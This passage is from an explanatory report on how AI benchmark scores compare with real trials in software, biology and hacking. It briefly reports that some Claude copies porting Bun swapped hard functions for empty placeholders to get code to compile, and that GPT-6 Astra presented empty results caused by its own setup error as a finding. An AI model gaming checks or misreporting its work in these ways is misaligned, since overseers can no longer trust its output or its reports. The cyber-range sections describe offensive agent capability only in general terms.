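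The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. The three models are also long out of date. A newer model could do much better by asking where it hurts before it answers, but only another trial with people could show whether it does, because a higher exam score would be weak evidence.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

The coding benchmark SWE-bench resembles real work more closely than exams do. It is built from repairs that programmers have already made to open-source projects. Its most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model receives the code as it was before the repair and a description of the problem, then writes a change to the code.

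A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. If a sorting function crashes on an empty list, for example, one test might give it an empty list while others check that it still sorts ordinary lists. The model's score is the share of problems for which every test passes.

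Some of these tests are too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so they can reject a different fix that works equally well. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems are flawed in some way.

The tests can also be too lenient, because they check what the code does and not whether anyone would want it in the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

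On average, the five models in the study passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 problems, but the maintainers would have accepted patches for only about 21%. Part of the difference comes from how strict or inconsistent reviewers are. When METR slipped in the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted years earlier, the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Dividing by 68% to allow for this raises the models' figure to a little over 30%, still about 24 percentage points below their test score.

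Some patches passed the tests but broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Of the 27 problems the maintainers checked, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a reviewer objects, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study is still good evidence that a score of 56% on SWE-bench did not mean a model could finish 56% of a project's repairs on its own.

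The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models have far surpassed it. The benchmark is also out of date. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among the best models, because it had flawed tests and some of its problems had leaked into training data. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

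### Did AI make programmers faster?

A patch that a maintainer would reject can still save time if it gives a programmer a good start. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, directly measured how long programmers took to complete their work in a randomised trial at METR. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

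The jobs took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24%. A job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, compared with the 46 they expected. After the study, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

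The programmers' forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell fairly well which jobs would be long. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and they still did after using it for weeks. This casts doubt on surveys in which workers report how much time AI saves.

Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and relied on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

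In an earlier experiment, programmers with AI finished 56% faster. They were writing a very basic web server that had to pass automatic tests, which takes almost no knowledge of an existing project. Both results could easily be right for their own settings. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to new projects or to programmers who don't know the code, and their sample of 16 people is small.

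The slowdown finding is also out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include no effect, but the estimates are probably too low. Many of the programmers admitted holding back jobs they did not want to do without AI, and those are presumably the jobs where it helps most. METR decided to change the study's design because too few people were willing to work without AI for the old design to remain reliable. That reluctance is some evidence that the tools had improved, though the first trial showed that programmers can like a tool that slows them down.

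### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The clearest sign of how far coding models had come by 2026 is the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and small mistakes in this work kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many such mistakes by refusing to compile code that contains them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026.

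Sumner began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner had up to 64 copies of Claude work at once on all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults in the result, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

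None of the code worked at first. Sorting out how the parts depended on each other revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies of Claude divided among themselves. The next step was to run Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Because the suite is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version without being changed. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six supported platforms, and he reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

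Sumner's main job was to watch for bad habits and change the instructions. Early on, copies of Claude undid each other's work by running commands that affected files they shared. Later, when told to get the code to compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. A new rule for the reviewing copies largely ended this within hours.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port. METR's trial gives reason to doubt such estimates by programmers, but even if this one is ten times too high, the port saved a great deal of work.

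The port introduced 19 known faults that a million checks did not catch, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a statement that checks an assumption runs in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent that Claude used is left out of the version that users receive. In one place that statement also did necessary work, so the program worked for developers but failed for some users. Against these faults, Sumner lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes.

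Sumner works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so outside evidence is valuable. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in a copy of Claude Code and considered this convincing evidence that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. That is deployment by this report's definition, and the method worked on a real product. But this is one case that became known because it went well, and nobody has published a count of large AI rewrites that teams abandoned.

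### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI models some of the tasks in his job, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first but had so many problems with style and accuracy that Ho would rather have started again.

The group then built a larger test from work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff grade the output by hand against requirements an employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. At that level, the staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

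GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher might make the same setup mistake, but would probably become suspicious when a fifth of the results came back empty. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

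The November round covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

Misses compound across a task's requirements, as errors do over the steps of a long task, so a model that meets 82% of requirements on average can still miss at least one on most tasks. If a model met each of ten requirements independently, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time at 65% per requirement, 14% at 82% and 60% at 95%. Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task will miss several at once, but compounding helps explain how average quality can rise for a long time before anyone can stop checking the work.

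The test also leaves out some successes. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps a test useful for comparing new models, but it means that "no task passed" applies only to the remaining tasks, not to all of Epoch's work.

### Why software went better

The same generation of models could rewrite half a million lines of code but fail to design a good chart. Sumner's project had three things that most of Epoch's tasks lacked, which helps explain the difference.

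The most important factor was that the work could be checked automatically. The old version of Bun defined the right behaviour for nearly everything the new one had to do, and the compiler and tests could find many mistakes without a person reading the code. Go similarly suited AlphaGo because it has a clear score. But no program can check whether a chart conveys its point or whether a research question is worth asking.

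A reliable test also makes retries valuable. If a model succeeds half the time, five independent attempts will include a success 97% of the time, and the test will identify it. Without such a test, someone has to read all five attempts. With a weak test, retries help less than the pass rate suggests. METR found, after adjusting for reviewers' strictness, that only about half of the patches that passed were good enough to accept. Repeating a task until a patch passes will raise the pass rate but won't by itself raise that share.

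The third was an expert supervisor who knew the code, could recognise a bad shortcut and had the authority to change how the work was done. METR's first trial also had expert supervisors, but they became slower. One likely reason is that they checked the AI's suggestions piece by piece on jobs they could do quickly themselves, whereas Sumner mostly corrected the process and let tests and other copies of the model check the code. Sumner also had a far better model. A fair comparison would require repeating the 2025 jobs with a 2026 model.

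The people in the Oxford trial could not test a diagnosis or judge which of several suggestions was sensible, and someone who is really ill may not get a second try.

### Whether scores at least rank models correctly

Benchmark scores could overstate how useful every model is and still rank the models correctly. METR stresses that its results are not a reason to stop comparing models with benchmarks. In its study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 51, and the maintainers also accepted many more patches from the newer model.

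Small differences in test scores are much less reliable. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the tests did not measure code quality, and GPT-5's code was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, but this does not solve the problem. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that two models can have nearly the same overall score but different strengths. The table lists index scores and narrower test results for three pairs of leading models.

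| Models | Epoch's overall index | Narrower tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 161 and 159 | SWE-bench Pro: 80.3% and 58.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 164 and 166 | Epoch's software index: 167 and 164; Epoch's own work: 65% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | About level | Epoch's own work: 82% and 65% |

In October the index was a good guide to performance on Epoch's own work, as two models with nearly equal index scores did equally well on the work. A month later it was a poor guide. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled that score but was 17 points behind on the work.

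That does not make Fable 5.2 the better model for everyone, because Epoch's test covers one small organisation's work and its staff decide what counts as good. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Both tests were meant to resemble real work, yet different models came first. A large lead on a relevant benchmark is decent evidence that one model will be more useful than another, but when two leading models are close, their order depends mostly on which jobs the testers chose.

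## Biology: virology tests against laboratory trials

A language model that can help a student through an unfamiliar experiment might also help somebody make a dangerous virus. Few people have the skills to do that, but a model might guide someone who lacks them. Developers and governments use *dangerous-capability evaluations* to test whether a model could give real help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. A high score on these evaluations is a warning, unlike a high score on the exam and coding tests that companies publish to show how useful a model is.

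People who are not alarmed usually point to *tacit knowledge*, the know-how learned at the laboratory bench that can't easily be got from text. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the need for it is a weak safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

### From written questions to the laboratory

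Researchers cannot ethically test the worry directly, so they use increasingly realistic substitutes. Written questions are the quickest, since a model can answer hundreds of them in an afternoon. In planning exercises, a person or a model designs an experiment or operates specialised software. In the most realistic tests, people do physical work with harmless materials in a supervised laboratory.

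A model's performance can drop before any laboratory work begins. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which software suited a given biological job. Many scored around 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when they had to work out what was needed from a realistic scenario. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse.

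### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in April 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which are about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. A score on the text-only version therefore covers less than half of the questions.

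The experts who provided the human scores answered questions in their own specialities, but they averaged just 21.1% on the text-only questions. The format is probably part of the reason, because test-takers must select every correct statement from a list. A list of five statements has 32 possible combinations, and someone who understands the problem well can still miss a correct statement.

OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities in early 2025, according to METR (2026). This is weak evidence that the model could get a beginner through an experiment. The experts do laboratory work for a living but got only about one text question in five right, so the test does not measure the minimum someone needs to know to succeed in a laboratory.

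By 2026, models had outscored experts on most biology tests of this kind, which made the tests less useful for safety decisions. A company could cite a score below the experts' as evidence that the risk was low, but once models had passed that level, a few more points were little help in estimating how much a beginner would gain from using them.

### Beginners with a model at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured that gain on eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the virology test. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tasks over two months, and 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds did the longer coding tasks. Participants with models were about four times as accurate as those without and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, though they often did worse than the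 models alone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Someone who writes a feasible plan may still be unable to carry it out.

### Active Site's trial

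In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether beginners could do the physical work. The study was an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of general training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous biology requests were switched off.

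Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety but no techniques, and gave each participant a goal, such as keeping cells alive over several generations. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

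Together, the three core tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus participants produced was harmless and could not replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
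| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Five people completed all three core tasks without a model, and four completed them with one. The models did not make most beginners competent virologists.

The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, about 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. Chance alone would produce a lead that large for the model group about one time in 40. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes a single positive result less convincing.

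Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few extra people who started well can put their group ahead on many steps at once. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even though few finished.

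### What the numbers rule out

Before seeing the results, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. The model group's completion rate was actually 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This is good evidence against the 15-point gain they had predicted.

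The result is much weaker evidence against the forecast that models would more than double a beginner's chances. The measured ratio between the two groups was 0.79, but its confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast ratio of 2.25. Only nine people succeeded, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the ratio a great deal.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the model doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

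Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a beginner with AI was 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but it is also quite possible that it gave none.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

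Lack of hands-on skill is the obvious explanation for the gap between the virology scores and the trial results. Most people in both groups failed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show things that are hard to explain in text, such as what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating a sample.

But many participants had already gone wrong before they picked up any equipment. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the model group's notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which is desk work that a model should be good at.

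The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who used both the right pieces and a suitable method.

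The models frequently gave wrong advice, which was often the cause of failure. Hands-on skill also mattered, because 17 people with a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate may overstate how well the rest of the group would have done with a correct plan, since people who plan carefully may also be more careful at the bench.

Users' questions probably also limited how much the models helped, as in the Oxford chatbot trial. A beginner may not know what to mention or which part of an answer looks suspicious. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to any of the OpenAI and Google models for which the researchers could count uploads.

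Better training might have helped. Participants had only four hours of general instruction, and testers often put much more effort into getting a model's best performance, which they call *elicitation*. But participants also had eight weeks to practise, and those who used the models more were not detectably better at growing cells. Over those weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

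### Evidence about newer models

Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, which are now well out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task, and that they cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. That is reasonable, but better advice would not have helped the participants who had a good plan and still failed in the lab.

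The AI Security Institute's results sound more alarming than Active Site's. According to Transformer, the institute's internal studies found that beginners "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. But some of Active Site's participants succeeded at hard tasks with only the internet, so the important figure is how many more succeed with a model. The institute also found that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. This fits the results of the written tests and suggests that a model could give good advice to someone who can describe what went wrong.

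OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a computer-based benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026. It tests whether models can interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and results of failed experiments that written tests tend to leave out.

OpenAI also reported a simulation in which its GPT-6.2 Astra model had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, without human guidance once it started. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company as saying it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Without one, a company can easily explain away a high score after seeing it. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few beginners would have.

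In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the same model without safeguards. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts in creative ways. This is reassuring about new threats, but someone copying a known method would not need the model to be creative.

### Reassurance or a minimum

METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial gave participants some advantages that a real attacker would not have. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. It also switched off the models' filters, which an attacker using a public model would have to get around.

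Other features of the trial may have made models look less useful than they could be. Participants worked for 156 hours in total, could not study the tasks at home and were not allowed to ask anyone for help. A determined person could spend much longer, learn to prompt a model well and use a newer one. METR points out that other people may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. For these reasons, some people treat the trial's result as a minimum estimate of how useful models can be.

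The reassuring reading is the better one for mid-2025 models and average beginners, because the trial directly measured what people could do, and they fell far short of what the forecasters had expected. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which have corrected some of the mistakes that held participants back.

An average can also obscure the people who matter most. Nine beginners completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of them had no AI. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. For this skill, at least, that supports Jia and colleagues' warning about relying on inexperience as a barrier, though most participants failed at the other core tasks. The trial did not include trained biologists, who have more skill and can better spot a model's mistakes.

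These findings are hard to turn into a probability of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future repeat of the trial found that models made beginners five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with only a doubling of the risk, presumably because an attacker has to do many things besides laboratory work.

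### Safeguards before proof

Some developers acted on the written tests without proof that models helped beginners do more in a laboratory. Lee and colleagues report that certain models' scores on virology troubleshooting and similar subjects led developers to strengthen protections. In RAND's tests, models that companies run on their own servers often refused to work with viral proteins, or a separate filter stopped them.

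This was a sensible way to use weak evidence, because one possible mistake is much more serious than the other. If the tests exaggerate the danger, models will refuse some scientists' legitimate questions. If a company waits for a trial and the danger is real, it may have no working filter when it needs one. METR estimates that recent filters took teams of engineers months to build, and recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

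Trials are also too slow to guide each release. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

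METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still a good guide, while companies continue to use those tests on every model. If a trial shows a large benefit to beginners, a company can tighten the filters on a model it runs itself. It can't do that for a model people have already downloaded, so developers who release models for download need stronger evidence of safety first.

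## Hacking: security contests against real attacks

An AI agent can carry out an entire cyberattack because all of it happens on computers, whereas the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial had to do the physical work themselves. Hacking tests can also be compared with real attacks. Governments reported a sharp rise in attacks in the autumn of 2026, months after tests had shown that AI models were getting much better at hacking.

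### Three kinds of security test

In a *capture-the-flag exercise*, a tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve the flag. A program can check the answer, so testers can run hundreds of these exercises with little effort. But each one tests a single skill, and testers tell the model that there is something to find.

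A *cyber range* is a simulated company network with many machines. To reach a goal, such as taking control of the whole network, the model has to complete dozens of steps in the right order. Many ranges have no defenders, so the model can do things that would set off alarms without anyone shutting it out. A real intruder also has to worry about being arrested or exposing a spying operation that took years to build.

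The third kind of test is a search for unknown flaws in software that people use. The searcher usually has the owner's permission. After finding a flaw, an attacker would still need an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of it, and a target that hasn't fixed the flaw. There is also no complete list of the flaws, so nobody can say what share a model missed.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, which had organised the desert races, planted flaws in real open-source software so that it had a known list to score against. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code and wrote fixes without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They fixed 43, or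 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found.

These totals combine all seven teams, so a single system would probably find fewer flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied fixes for 11 real flaws. These results are better evidence of usefulness than the 86%, but they can't be turned into a success rate.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" meant any successful piece of work, such as proving that a flaw existed or submitting a fix, so $152 is not the price of finding and fixing a flaw. The presentation also shows that the teams spent $359,000 on computing altogether. Dividing that by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 each, which somewhat overstates the cost because the teams often duplicated each other's work. Neither figure includes salaries.

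After the final, DARPA and a partner agency offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000. The methods worked outside the contest, but the teams first had to change their tools, because software maintainers needed reports they could read and the contest had required only data for a scoring program. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, built a new system to analyse medical devices.

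Prize money paid for much of this work, so it is weak evidence of demand. DARPA most wanted to help the companies that run power, water and hospital systems, but they have been slow to sign up. Theori, which came third, had agreements with fewer than five of them. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher there, said that some did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission.

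Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, pointed out that self-driving cars took years to reach the market after the agency's first race. The bug-finding systems were doing useful work within months, largely because software maintainers can check a proposed fix before accepting it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release publicly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software, and offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

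The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

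In May, AISI tested a newer version, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts and also solved a second one (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as reliable. But doubling the success rate on a task this long takes only a small improvement at each step. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right 96.3% of the time to finish in three attempts out of ten, and 98.4% to finish in six.

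AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside. The test network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

AISI therefore built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it.

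| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

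GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Zero Energy was still easier than many real networks in some ways. It had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users face. However, human guidance or a bigger budget might have improved the results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same head start, so the network was hard enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next.

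### Whether Mythos Preview was a leap

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them.

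Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks for exploiting flaws into one index. On it, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The critics had been misled partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. AISI's April results seem to have come from that early version too, while Anthropic's partners had the stronger one from the start. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which left little room for a better model to pull ahead.

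Nobody had a good benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a leap in AI capability, but Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Separating the two explanations would require testing an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

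The people who maintain the software also disagreed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models like it, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division considered the model better than earlier ones.

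The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most closely checked software in the world, were much less impressed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the AI tools the project already used. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could equally mean that curl has so few flaws left that even a far better model would have found almost nothing. Former DARPA finalists weren't surprised by Mythos Preview either, although they had a rival product to promote.

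Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in this area was mostly in sorting real flaws from false reports. A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a flaw exists, which saves maintainers from investigating every report.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates. But Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by 22 September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

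Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that was built for authorised security testing and lets an AI model decide what to try next. They ran it on cheap models that anyone can download, or on commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that let AI make decisions in this way. Its analyst Eric Loui said many got good enough results from older models with weak safeguards.

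None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers gained speed, thoroughness and low cost.

Unlike the NCSC, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published a count. The figures below, from its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), are the monthly number of reports of personal data exposed through unauthorised access.

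| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
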